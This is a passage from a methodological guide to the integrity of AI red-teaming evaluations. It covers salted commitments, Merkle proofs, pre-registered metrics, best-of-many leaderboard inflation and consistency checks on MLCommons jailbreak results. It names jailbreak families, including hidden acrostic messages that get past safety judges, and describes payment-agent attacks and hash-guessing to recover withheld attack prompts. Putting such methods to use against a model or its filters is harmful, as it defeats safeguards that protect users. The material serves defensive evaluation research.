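The labels can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found 34 texts that appeared on both the malicious and the benign side of their collection. In one case, a single source labelled two records malicious and two benign, though all four had the same text. The labels may have described the test case around each text instead of the text itself. Hashing revealed the conflicting labels but could not show which were correct, so they removed all 34 texts from the main benchmark.

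A matching hash does not show that the run used the frozen files. A tester could freeze one set of prompts and send the model another. To rule this out, an outsider needs random audits of the frozen items or a secure enclave like the one *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes for private tests.

A hash also doesn't record when it was calculated, because the tester would get the same string whether they calculated it before the run or a week after.

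Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a study of defences for AI coding agents, give an unusually exact freeze record. They froze the manifest for one experiment at 14:39:35 UTC on 16 November 2026 and began the run nine seconds later, at 14:39:44. For another experiment the next day, the gap was eight seconds. To show that the results did not influence the pack, a tester needs the freeze to come before the run, and a gap of a few seconds is enough.

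However, the two times come from the researchers' own records. The researchers report no outside timestamp and had not released the files when they wrote the paper, so readers have to trust them about the order. A service that signs receipts immediately could have confirmed the order. Services that record hashes on a public blockchain often take hours, so a tester who uses one should wait for the confirmation before starting the run.

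The rest of the freeze record shows why a tester should hash files as well as name a code version. The manifest for the first experiment lists 42 file hashes, a hash of the model, a container identifier and a code revision. The code had uncommitted changes, so the revision alone does not identify what ran, but the file hashes do. The launch program also checked the file and model hashes before each run. This would catch an accidental edit partway through the experiment, but it would not reassure someone who distrusted the researchers, because they controlled the program too.

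Even a reliable timestamp proves only that the manifest existed by a certain moment. The tester may already have tried several versions of the prompts in private and frozen the one with the best result. Singh and Srinivasa disclose a milder form of this problem, in that they had explored the tasks in the second experiment before freezing them. They describe the freeze as covering execution and measurement, not as a test on fresh material.

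A dishonest tester could also submit ten manifests to an anonymous timestamping service and later reveal only the one with the most favorable results. A registry makes this harder if it lists every entry under the tester's name, because readers can ask what happened to the other nine.

For a model with downloadable weights, the tester can also prove that the reported run came after the freeze. They can write in the manifest that the run's random seeds, the numbers that determine its chance choices, will come from a value that a public source will publish the next day. Nobody knows that value at the time of the freeze, so an auditor with access to the prompts can confirm the timing by rerunning a few of them with those seeds. The tester could still run private trials with other seeds.

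### Guessing what is behind a hash

A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can guess a text, hash it and see whether the result matches. If there are few plausible texts, someone can try them all, so a plain hash doesn't keep the text secret.

MLCommons could easily have made the mistake of publishing a plain SHA-256 hash of each of its 264 seed prompts to prove that they were frozen. Anyone could then have downloaded the public set of about 12,000 prompts that the seeds came from, hashed them all in less than a second on a laptop, and looked for the 264 matches. This would have identified every seed if MLCommons had used the prompts unchanged. If it had corrected spelling or spacing, the guesser would have had to try a few variants of each prompt.

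Developers would then know which 264 requests to train on, and attackers would have the tested shortlist.

Publishing plain hashes of the attack prompts could be worse. Suppose an outsider gathered 100 published attacks and tried 20 settings of each on the 264 seeds they had identified. They would have 528,000 candidate prompts, which a laptop can hash in seconds. Every match would reveal a finished attack prompt and show which attack was used with which seed. This works for attacks that follow a fixed recipe, such as a cipher or a story template. It would usually fail if a language model had rewritten the request, because the outsider would be unlikely to reproduce the exact wording.

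Other parts of a pack are just as easy to guess. A label is either "safe" or "unsafe", so its plain hash reveals which it is. Models often refuse in stock phrases, so someone with a list of those phrases could use plain hashes of the responses to count a system's refusals. If a tester publishes a prompt with one dangerous term redacted, together with a plain hash of the full prompt, a guesser only has to try terms until the hash matches.

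### Salted commitments

The repair is to add a long random string, or salt, to each item before hashing it. For prompt `BB-0137`, the tester generates 32 random bytes and calculates:

`commitment = SHA-256(salt + identifier + prompt)`

The plus signs mean joining the pieces end to end. The tester publishes the commitment and keeps the salt and the prompt private. Someone who correctly guesses that the prompt is "Explain how to open the blue box" can't confirm the guess, because they would also have to guess the salt. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible salts of that length, far too many to try.

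To reveal the prompt later, the tester releases it with its salt, and anyone can recompute the hash. The tester can't substitute a different prompt, because nobody knows how to find a second combination of salt and prompt with the same hash.

Each item needs its own salt. If all 264 seeds shared one, revealing a single seed would reveal the salt, and the 12,000 guesses would work on the rest. The salts should also all be the same length. Otherwise the tester could later claim that the last few characters of a salt belonged to the text after it.

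The tester also has to keep the salts safe. Anyone who steals them can start guessing the prompts again. If the tester loses them, they can never prove which prompts the commitments were made from, even if they still have every prompt.

Private files in the manifest also need salting if their contents are guessable. A file that holds only the judge's name and threshold may have just a few hundred plausible versions. A file of 264 long attack prompts is much harder to guess, because the guesser would have to get every prompt right and in order. But salting takes almost no effort, so a tester can salt everything they withhold.

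### Proving that one prompt belongs to the set

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. With it, a tester can show a developer one prompt that made its model misbehave, and prove that the prompt was in the frozen set without revealing the others.

The tester puts the 264 commitments in order and adds 248 copies of a filler value to make 512, because the method is simplest when the number of entries is a power of two. These 512 entries are the leaves of the tree. The tester joins them in pairs and hashes each pair to get 256 new hashes, then repeats this with the new hashes until only one, the root, remains. The root depends on every prompt, and the tester puts it in the manifest.

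To prove that `BB-0137` belongs to the set, the tester gives the developer the prompt, its salt, its position and nine other hashes. The developer then:

1. calculates the commitment for `BB-0137`;
2. joins it to the first of the nine hashes, which is the commitment for its neighbour, `BB-0138`, and hashes the pair;
3. joins the result to the second hash, which stands for the next two prompts, and hashes again;
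4. continues in this way until all nine hashes are used up, and compares the final result with the root in the manifest.

If the two match, the prompt was in the frozen set. The nine hashes take up 288 bytes, and the other 263 prompts stay hidden.

The salts are still necessary. If the tester had built the tree from plain hashes of the MLCommons seeds, a proof about one seed could expose three others. The proof includes the neighbouring seed's hash, which anyone could match by hashing all 12,000 seeds. The second hash in the proof is derived from two more seeds, and a laptop could easily try all of the about 144 million ordered pairs.

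For a set this small, a tester doesn't really need a tree. The full list of 264 commitments is only 8,448 bytes. If the tester publishes it, the developer can check `BB-0137` against line 137. The list also shows how many items there are, whereas a tester who publishes only a root has to state the number separately and say which positions hold filler. A tree is more useful for large sets. With a million prompts, the list would be 32 megabytes, but a proof would need only 20 hashes.

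With either method, a tester who chooses which prompts to reveal can pick the best ones, because a proof of membership doesn't show whether a prompt is typical of the set.

### Hashes in published research

The usefulness of a published hash depends on who can obtain the same bytes. In *FVA-RAG*, Ravishankara (2025) tested a system that looks for evidence against its own draft answers. To keep the evidence constant, the study used two saved files of web search results instead of live searches. Ravishankara did not redistribute the files because they contained other people's text, but published their names, exact sizes and SHA-256 hashes.

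Readers can't use those hashes without the files, and they can't rebuild the files by searching again, because search results change. The hashes still commit Ravishankara to particular files, so another researcher who gets a copy can confirm that it is the one the paper describes. The paper's publication date is also a rough outside timestamp, showing that the files existed by then but not that they existed before the experiment.

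Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) solved a similar problem better in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They built a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that shop and pay for people. To measure false alarms, they took harmless product descriptions from public research datasets, but they could not redistribute all of the text. They released each record's identifier, a digest of its exact text, its place in the study and the script that builds the collection. Anyone can fetch the records from the original datasets, run the script and confirm that their collection matches byte for byte. If a dataset has changed since, the digests show which records differ.

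The same kind of matching would expose the MLCommons seeds, but it does no harm here because the product descriptions are not secret. A tester should therefore use plain hashes for material that others are meant to find and salted commitments for material meant to stay secret.

Louck and colleagues also recorded a digest of each raw model response, and they don't change a round of test scenarios after publishing it. Each scenario has a tag for its round, so anyone reporting a result can name the exact version of the test it came from.

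In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang and colleagues publish the exact text of 9,735 of the 9,740 add-ons, so anyone can hash those and compare. Some sources do not clearly allow redistribution of the complete packages. For those packages, they provide the source's revision, the record identifiers and checksums (hashes used to check a copy), and users can fetch the originals under the source's own terms.

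The remaining five add-ons contained credentials that might unlock someone's account. Wang and colleagues released sanitised versions, whose hashes differ from those of the texts used in the experiments. If a release includes a plain hash of the original and only the credential is missing, someone could use the hash to check guesses at it. This would fail for a long random key but might work for a short password.

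Wang and colleagues also set rules for later changes. They can correct the documentation without changing the frozen data, but if they correct a label or add a source, they have to issue a new release with new hashes. The old release stays available, so readers can still interpret earlier results using the version they refer to.

### Publishing hashed answers

The methods so far hide the prompts, but *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a protocol that publishes the questions and hides the answers. The protocol is meant for tests of dangerous knowledge, where a public answer key would be a guide to the subject.

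Experts write questions and hash their answers. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashed answers, and the experts hash their answers to those too. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree, and never sees an answer in plain text. The published test consists of the remaining questions and their agreed hashes. A developer puts a question to its model, hashes the model's answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

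The hash of a model's answer matches the published hash only if the two answers are identical, so each question needs a single answer with a standard form, such as the name of a chemical. This rules out most jailbreak tests, because a model can word the same instructions in thousands of ways, and each wording has a different hash.

Hashmarks are also open to guessing. Each answer is hashed with its question as the salt, and the questions are public so that anyone can check their answers. The salt stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes for every question, but the attacker can still try a list of likely answers to any one question, which would take at most two attempts if the answer is yes or no.

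The protocol's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings *Hashmarks* suggests, one attempt takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. An attacker with a list of 100,000 chemical names would need up to 69 days on one core, or about 17 hours on 100 cores.

A language model can shorten the search. If it can't name the right chemical but usually includes it among its 100 best guesses, the attacker needs less than two hours on one core. *Hashmarks* acknowledges this weakness but offers no complete solution. Telling developers only how many answers were right would not solve the problem, because an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total changed.

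The protocol also relies on developers to report their own scores. A developer whose model answers every question correctly can claim that it failed them all, and the published hashes can't show otherwise.

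## Fixing the metrics and publishing the results

The same labels can give different attack success rates under different counting rules, as the disputed responses in C-SafeQA showed. A tester therefore needs to write the rules before the run and freeze them with the prompts.

### Decisions to make before the run

These rules would suit an invented test that sends 200 attack prompts to one model:

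| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Primary metric | The attack success rate across all the prompts. Every other figure is secondary. |
| Denominator | All 200 prompts, minus the exclusions. |
| Exclusions | Responses that the judge labels disputed, and prompts with no response after the retries. The report gives the number of each. |
| Refusals | A refusal or an empty reply counts as safe. |
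| Failed calls | The tester retries three times. The report also gives the rate with every missing response counted as unsafe. |
| Judge | One named version, with fixed instructions and thresholds. |
| Attempts | One response per prompt. |
| Statistical test | A 95% interval for the rate, and a paired test at the 5% level for any comparison with another model. |
| Stopping rule | The run ends after 200 prompts, whatever the results. |

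How a tester counts failed calls can substantially change the reported rate of unsafe responses. Suppose 20 of 200 calls fail and 27 of the other 180 calls return unsafe responses. The rate is 15% if the tester excludes the failed calls, 13.5% if the tester counts them as safe and 23.5% if the tester counts them as unsafe.

It can also be unclear what counts as a refusal. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested whether attackers could trick AI agents into sending money. In 582 cases, the model's provider blocked the prompt before the model saw it, and 538 of those involved one model, GPT-6 Astra. Uchibeke kept all 582 in the denominator as cases in which no money moved. That is right for measuring the provider's whole service, but it may make the model itself look more resistant than it is.

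The rule for excluding tasks is the easiest to abuse. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes drydock-eval, a kit for testing whether a change to a small coding agent helps it solve more tasks. Nguyen simulated the kit's decision rule on agents no better than the original, and it wrongly passed fewer than 2% of them. When the simulated tester could drop the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, the rule wrongly passed 32% on a set of 72 tasks and 41% on a set of 200.

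Some exclusions are reasonable. Maple and colleagues ran twelve attacks but left one out of the MLCommons figures because of a limitation in the judge. A tester who excludes results should say when they decided to do so and, if possible, report the figures with and without them.

The number of attempts per prompt changes what an attack success rate means. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are unsound because one rate counts a single attempt per prompt and the other counts the best of several. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working on any prompt. The expected rate is 10% with one attempt per prompt, but 65% if a prompt counts as a success when any of ten attempts works. If the attack instead always works on 10% of the prompts and never on the rest, both rates are 10%. Readers therefore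 can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how success varies between prompts.

That variation depends on the model's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled repeated responses to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the wording is). The single-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success on individual prompts became much more varied.

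A stopping rule prevents testers from ending the run when the results suit them. Suppose a tester compares two equally safe models in five equal batches, checks for a difference at the 5% level after each batch, and stops as soon as one appears. The tester will report a false difference about 14% of the time rather than 5%.

### A sealed run

In a sealed run, the tester freezes everything, runs the test once and reports the result, whatever it is. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) used this approach to test a filter for AI coding agents. The filter is a language model that reads each prompt before the agent does and blocks passwords, personal data and other secrets, following a policy written in ordinary language.

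Park and colleagues created 2,000 artificial prompts. They used 421 to write the policy and 435 to improve it, and reserved a hidden set of 217 and a final test set of 927. Prompts built from the same template never appeared in both the development and the evaluation sets, because otherwise the policy could have scored well by covering templates its authors had already seen. They then:

1. ran a pilot on 100 of the prompts meant for improving the policy, to check the equipment and the planned sample size;
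2. revised the policy without looking at the two reserved sets;
3. froze the policy, the evaluation code and the analysis scripts, and recorded a hash of the policy;
4. generated all the predictions in one session, with no changes allowed afterwards.

They had also fixed two main metrics and a target for each. The filter had to stop significantly more than 90% of sensitive prompts, either by blocking them or by sending them for review. It also had to block few enough harmless prompts that the top of the 95% interval for that rate stayed below 5%. On the final test, it stopped 355 of 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and blocked 17 of 559 harmless ones (3.0%, interval up to 4.8%). The second result only just met its target, so it matters that they set the limit beforehand.

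Even with this protocol, the 3.0% false positive rate was measured on a different filter from the one Park and colleagues describe. Their design blocks a prompt whenever the model's output is malformed. In the final test, 93 of the 927 outputs were malformed, but a fallback program extracted a decision from them instead. If harmless prompts were as likely as the rest to produce malformed outputs, about 56 of the 93 came from harmless prompts, and blocking them all would have raised the false positive rate to roughly 13%. The fallback may have been part of the frozen code, in which case nobody added it afterwards to improve the result.

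The appendix prints the policy next to its hash but replaces the policy's 12 examples with a placeholder, so readers can't recreate the file to check the hash. Park and colleagues call their tests "pre-registered" without naming a registry.

A sealed run doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. According to the abstract, the same policy stopped 86.4% to 96.5% of sensitive prompts across four models, but the results table gives 64.1% for one of them. Readers can catch the discrepancy only because the paper includes the full table.

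### Choosing the best of several runs

A tester can follow every rule above but still run the test on several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found developers doing this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard.

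The site let developers test unreleased models privately without having to publish the scores. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4 in 2025. According to the conference abstract of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then made one model public, and it ranked second.

The best of several scores is too high on average even if all the models are equally good, because the winner is usually one that got lucky. Suppose a developer has several variants of a model, each with an 85% chance of responding safely to any prompt in a frozen set of 200. The developer tests them all and publishes the best result:

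| Variants tested | Average published safe share | Average published attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| 27 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

With 27 variants, the published attack success rate is about a third lower than the true rate, even though all the variants are equally safe. A hash of the test set does not prevent this, because all 27 runs used the same frozen prompts and therefore match the same hash.

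Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena, as the site is now called, correctly replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the intervals around the two scores overlap. But a developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from that noise by publishing the higher one.

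The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with models on it.

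Arena also argues that the bias fades as new votes come in after a model's release. Its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants, but Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would make every score public, with no option to retract it.

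A frozen test gets no new votes, so the tester has to collect new evidence deliberately. In the example above, if the tester ran the winning variant again, its safe share would return to about 85% on average. Testing with new prompts is a better check than a rerun, because a variant may also happen to suit the old prompts.

Nguyen did this three times with drydock-eval. Each time, Nguyen compared several modified agents with the original on 48 tasks, then compared the best one with the original again on different tasks. In the first round, the three best agents beat the original by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 percentage points. On the new tasks, the first two scored 0.35 and 0.39 points below the original, and the third scored 4.1 points above it. Nguyen calculates that the best of five agents with no real advantage would lead by 2.4 points on average in the first round.

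### Totals, categories and rows

After the run, the tester has to decide how much detail to publish: totals, totals by category, or a table with one row per response. None of these requires releasing any prompts or responses.

| Release | What readers can calculate | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | The overall rate, and an interval that treats every response as independent | Where the failures occurred |
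| Totals by category | The rate for each category, and whether the categories add up to the total | Whether two models failed on the same prompts |
| One row per response | Paired comparisons, intervals that allow for related prompts, and rates under different exclusion rules | Whether the labels are right |

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 attack prompts and each give 20 unsafe responses. Their totals are identical, but either of these patterns could lie behind them:

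| Outcome | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models unsafe | 18 | 2 |
| Only A unsafe | 2 | 18 |
| Only B unsafe | 2 | 18 |
| Neither unsafe | 78 | 62 |

In pattern 1, the models share almost all their weaknesses. In pattern 2, they have different ones, so an attacker who can use both models succeeds with 38 prompts, compared with 22 in pattern 1. The difference between the models is zero in both patterns, but its 95% interval is about 4 points either way in pattern 1 and 12 in pattern 2.

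The pairing can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Suppose A gives 20 unsafe responses and B gives 12. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the prompts on which the models differ and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly. If B failed only on prompts that A also failed, the models differ on eight prompts, all in B's favour, and the p-value is 0.008. If they failed on entirely different prompts, the split is 20 to 12 and the p-value is 0.22. To run the test, readers need either the number of prompts that each model alone failed or rows that use the same prompt number for both models.

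The rows also need a group number for related prompts, such as those made from the same seed, because related prompts tend to succeed or fail together. The third winning agent in Nguyen's experiments solved 118 of 512 runs, compared with 97 for the original. The lead is 2.9 times the standard deviation Nguyen would expect from repeating the same tasks. But some of the tasks came from the same software project, and a test that grouped them by project gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04. Nguyen had set the threshold at 0.025 in advance, so the agent failed.

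### Row-level releases in practice

*APort Vault* is one of the largest releases of this kind. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI banking agent break its payment rules. He replayed them on 14 models, with and without a program that checks each payment against the rules. The release has one row for each of the 225,964 evaluations completed, out of 244,776 planned.

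Some differences between the two conditions are visible in the rows but not in the totals. Across 68,970 matched pairs at the three main difficulty levels, the agents requested a payment 25,362 times without the checking program and 25,420 times with it. The totals differ by only 58, but the results differed in 1,220 pairs.

The rows also show that few attackers caused the failures. Without the program, 140 payments at those levels went to forbidden recipients, all from 24 of the contest's sessions and 67 from a single session. With the program, no payments did in 69,297 evaluations. If the evaluations were independent, the true rate would almost certainly be below 0.0043%. Uchibeke instead counts the 790 sessions that the attacks came from, which gives a more cautious limit of 0.38%.

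Uchibeke lists five quantities that nobody can recompute from the public rows:

- each judge's own verdict, before the two judges' verdicts were combined;
- whether the checking program would have allowed a given payment;
- the point in the conversation at which the attack succeeded;
- the reason codes for refused payments;
- the number of cached tokens, which matters only for costs.

The analysis script marks the affected tables as unavailable instead of printing different numbers. The count of successful payments is also 34 short at the main levels, because one provider's terms prevented Uchibeke from publishing its model's transcripts. The paper is inconsistent, because it also promises that readers can check the judges' agreement and every count in the main tables from the public data. Readers have good reason to check the results, since Uchibeke founded the company that sells the checking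 program.

*APort Vault* includes the attack text but withholds the software that ran the attacks, the judges' instructions and the signing keys. Nguyen's release is closer to locked reporting. It has 5,024 rows, one per agent run, and leaves out prompts, outputs, code changes and error messages. Each row gives the agent version, task, software project, outcome, duration, token count and how the run ended. Nguyen withheld the agents because the competition they were built for was still running, not because they were dangerous.

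Those rows are enough for paired comparisons. For example, two agents solved 37 and 38 of the same 70 tasks, but their results differed on 11. But readers can't rebuild most of the agents and know only what kind of change each one involved. Nguyen also discloses that one set of runs is missing because its rows could not be retrieved.

Yang and colleagues took almost the opposite approach with C-SafeQA, the Chinese safety benchmark. They published the prompts and responses but withheld the internal policy that defines what is unsafe, including its 269 specific risks, and the records linking each prompt to a risk and a seed. Readers can therefore read a response and disagree with its label, which is impossible with Nguyen's rows, but they can't check the label against the detailed policy.

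They also lack the group numbers that link each attack prompt to its plain original. Without these, readers would have to match the prompts by hand to compare each pair or calculate a sound interval. Neutral seed numbers would have solved this without revealing the policy, but they would have made it easier to work out the attack templates from matched pairs.

### What results can tell an attacker

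MLCommons withheld per-system results partly to avoid pointing attackers to the weakest model. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, name the most vulnerable of their four models in each of seven risk categories. Kimi-K2.5, which anyone can download, is the most vulnerable in six. Another chart shows each model's results by attack, so an attacker can choose a method as well as a model.

Results for judges can be just as informative, because companies use similar models to filter harmful responses. Yang and colleagues found that the two attacks that hide a message in the first characters of successive lines succeeded most often. The seven judges missed most of the unsafe responses to these attacks, and even the best judge caught only 26% for one of them. Developers need these results to improve their filters, but attackers also learn from them which method is likely to get past both the model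 and the filter.

Withholding a figure doesn't help if readers can work it out by subtraction. Suppose a tester sends a model 24 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories and reports 30 unsafe responses overall. The tester publishes the counts for ten categories, which add up to 19, and withholds the count for weapons. Anyone can subtract 19 from 30 and find that the model responded unsafely to 11 of the 24 weapons prompts, or 46%.

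Rounding the overall rate barely helps. If the tester reports it only as 11%, the total must be 28, 29 or 30, so the weapons count is 9, 10 or 11. A better solution is to withhold a second category as well, so that readers learn only the sum of the two. The second category needs a reasonably large count, because if it is close to zero, the sum is almost the same as the weapons count.

Readers can also work out a single system's result by subtracting across reports. If one report pools eight systems and another pools seven of them from the same run, the difference is the eighth system's result. A developer that knows its own result can subtract it from a pool of two to learn its competitor's. The tester should therefore compare each new table with everything already published.

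### The minimum contents of a locked report

A locked report should contain at least:

- the name and version of the pack, the hash of its manifest and the outside timestamp;
- the exact system under test, its settings and the dates of the run;
- the counting rules as they stood before the run, with every later change and the reason for it;
- the number of prompts planned, sent, answered, refused, failed and excluded, for each system;
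- the number of attempts per prompt, and how the tester combined them;
- the judge's version, or a reason for withholding it, and its error rates, including how often it misses unsafe responses, how often it flags safe ones, and what happens to disputed or unreadable verdicts;
- counts as well as percentages, for both plain requests and attacks;
- margins of error, with the method and the way it groups related prompts;
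- paired counts for any comparison between systems, if the tester doesn't publish rows;
- every other run on the same pack, including pilots, unpublished variants and abandoned attempts;
- a list of what the tester withheld and why, and of the published figures that outsiders can't recompute;
- the tester's financial and working ties to the developers of the systems.

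## Recomputing a published result without the attack data

MLCommons published totals and hazard rates for its jailbreak benchmark, but no prompts, responses or individual labels. Outsiders can still check whether those figures are consistent with each other and with the design of the experiment. The five checks below, which are not MLCommons's own work, use only its published numbers and need little more than a calculator.

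Maple and colleagues tested eight systems on eleven hazards, with 24 seed prompts for each hazard. They sent every seed to every system in plain form, then transformed the seeds with jailbreak attacks and sent them again. They report results for eleven attacks. The judge labelled 11.08% of the responses to plain prompts unsafe, and 18.65% of the responses to attacks. The difference of 7.57 percentage points is the Resilience Gap.

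| Hazard | Plain (published) | Unsafe out of 192 (calculated) | Under attack (published) | Gap in points (published) | Largest attack total that fits (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 10 | 14.78% | 9.57 | 312 of 2,111 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 22 | 19.74% | 8.29 | 417 of 2,112 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 34 | 21.79% | 4.08 | 460 of 2,111 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 27 | 22.66% | 8.60 | 478 of 2,109 |
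| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 7 | 17.85% | 14.20 | 377 of 2,112 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 17 | 20.45% | 11.59 | 431 of 2,108 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 34 | 20.60% | 2.89 | 435 of 2,112 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 14 | 16.87% | 9.58 | 356 of 2,110 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 27 | 16.05% | 1.99 | 339 of 2,112 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 39 | 17.67% | −2.64 | 373 of 2,111 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 3 | 16.67% | 15.11 | 352 of 2,111 |

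### Check 1: the averages

The eleven plain rates average 11.08% and the eleven attack rates average 18.65%, which match the published totals. This makes a typing error in the table unlikely, but the averages would still match if the judge had mislabelled half the responses.

Readers can also use the published averages to work out the mean gap for the larger systems. Maple and colleagues report a mean gap of about 21 points for the three smaller systems and 7.57 points for all eight. If every system counts equally, the eight gaps must add up to about 61 points (8 × 7.57), and the three smaller systems contribute about 63 (3 × 21). The five larger systems must therefore average about −0.5 points, so the overall increase in unsafe responses comes entirely from the three smaller ones.

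The same method doesn't work for the attack categories, because a reader would need to know how many of the eleven attacks belong to each category to average their rates. Role-play and templates had the highest published rate, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. Direct overrides, encoding tricks and two kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

### Check 2: whole numbers behind the plain rates

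Researchers in other fields already test published scores for consistency. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes numerical tests of whether a set of scores could have come from the stated experiment. The tests work because the underlying counts must add up to the size of the test set and the scores depend on one another. *mlscorecheck* (2023) presents software for such tests. Similar techniques had earlier exposed systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina.

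For MLCommons, eight systems each answered 24 plain seeds per hazard, which gives 192 responses per hazard. Every plain rate should therefore be a whole number divided by 192, and all eleven are. For example, 3/192 is 1.56% and 39/192 is 20.31%. The eleven counts add up to 234 out of 2,112 responses, or 11.08%.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Only about 2% of percentages with two decimal places match a whole number of responses out of 192, so the chance that eleven arbitrary ones would all match is less than one in a billion billion. A reader who didn't know the design could have worked out the number of responses, since 192 is the smallest that can produce both 1.56% and 3.65%.

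The fit also suggests that MLCommons scored every system's response to every plain seed. If one response had been missing from the violent crimes category, the rate would have been 3/191, or 1.57%.

### Check 3: the missing denominators

The attack rates don't fit so neatly. If MLCommons applied all eleven attacks to all 24 seeds and scored a response from every system, each hazard would have 24 × 11 × 8 = 2,112 responses. (The plain responses also total 2,112, but only because there happen to be as many attacks as hazards.)

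Five of the published rates are impossible with that denominator. For child sexual exploitation, the published rate is 14.78%, but 312 unsafe responses would give 14.77% and 313 would give 14.82%. The rates for hate, intellectual property, sex-related crimes and sexual content also don't match any whole number of unsafe responses.

Maple and colleagues evidently subtracted before rounding, because the rounded rates for defamation differ by 8.28 points and the published gap is 8.29. Counts out of 2,112 fail to reproduce the published gaps for two more hazards. For violent crimes, 352 out of 2,112 gives the right attack rate but a gap of 15.10 instead of 15.11. For non-violent crimes, 432 out of 2,112 gives a gap of 11.60 instead of 11.59.

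The cause may be trivial, such as a few failed calls or unreadable verdicts. The last column of the table gives the largest total, up to 2,112, that fits both the rate and the gap. Those totals add up to only 13 fewer than the 23,232 responses that the full design would produce.

But much smaller totals fit too. For intellectual property, 478 out of 2,109, 477 out of 2,105 and 453 out of 1,999 all give 22.66%. If the last were correct, 113 responses would be missing. Counting them all as safe would lower the rate to 21.4%, and counting them all as unsafe would raise it to 26.8%. Readers can't recover the denominators, so they can't tell whether missing responses matter.

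The design may also never have been fully crossed, because the prompts that replaced failed transformations came from other attacks in the same category. This kept the total the same but gave some attacks more prompts than others.

One of Maple and colleagues' calculations depends on how evenly the responses were divided among the attacks. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight systems tested, had also helped to generate the prompts for one attack, which may have made it look less safe than it is. They kept the results and calculated the most that removing that attack could change them. If the system's unsafe rate under attack were 40%, removing the attack could lower it by at most 6 points. That figure is correct if the attack supplied exactly one eleventh of the responses, and they say it supplied roughly that share.

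### Check 4: margins of error

The 1.56% rate for violent crimes comes from three unsafe responses out of 192. If all 192 responses were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 4.5%. Indiscriminate weapons, the hazard with the next lowest rate, had four more unsafe responses, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance.

The responses are not independent, because all eight systems answered the same 24 seeds. All three unsafe responses could come from a single seed that three systems failed to detect as harmful. If the correlation between any two systems' results on the same seed were 0.2, the 192 responses would carry about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 0.3–7.2%. An outsider would need the labels grouped by seed to estimate the real correlation.

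Adding attacks produces many more responses but no more seeds. If the roughly 2,112 responses for violent crimes were independent, the attack rate would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. With the same correlation of 0.2 among the 88 responses to each seed, the margin would be almost 7 points. Sampling error of that size could not explain the increase from 1.56% to 16.67%, but it could explain the 1.99-point gap for suicide and self-harm. Maple and colleagues recognise that 24 seeds per hazard is the smallest sample in their process and the easiest to enlarge.

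### Check 5: the judge's error rates

If the true share of unsafe responses is *p*, a judge with the published error rates (16.4% of unsafe responses missed, 37.9% of safe ones flagged) should report:

`observed rate = p(1 − 0.164) + (1 − p)(0.379) = 0.379 + 0.457p`

The judge's published error rates can't apply uniformly to the benchmark's responses. If they did, the judge would flag 37.9% of responses even if every one were safe, but the observed rates are 11.08% and 18.65%. No hazard's rate exceeds 22.66%, and even the rate for role-play attacks is only 35.7%.

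This matters because readers might want to use the error rates to correct the results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978, which solves the same equation for the true rate:

`p = (observed rate − 0.379) / 0.457`

An observed rate of 50% would become 26.5%. The division also makes any sampling error in the observed rate about 2.2 times as large. The error rates add further uncertainty, so Lee and colleagues provide an interval that accounts for both. But for the MLCommons totals, the formula gives impossible rates of −59% for plain requests and −42% under attack.

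The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for safe and unsafe responses in the benchmark as in the set used to measure those rates. It remains valid if the two sets contain different proportions of unsafe responses. So either the published error rates are wrong, or the responses or the judge differ in some other way.

### The labelled set

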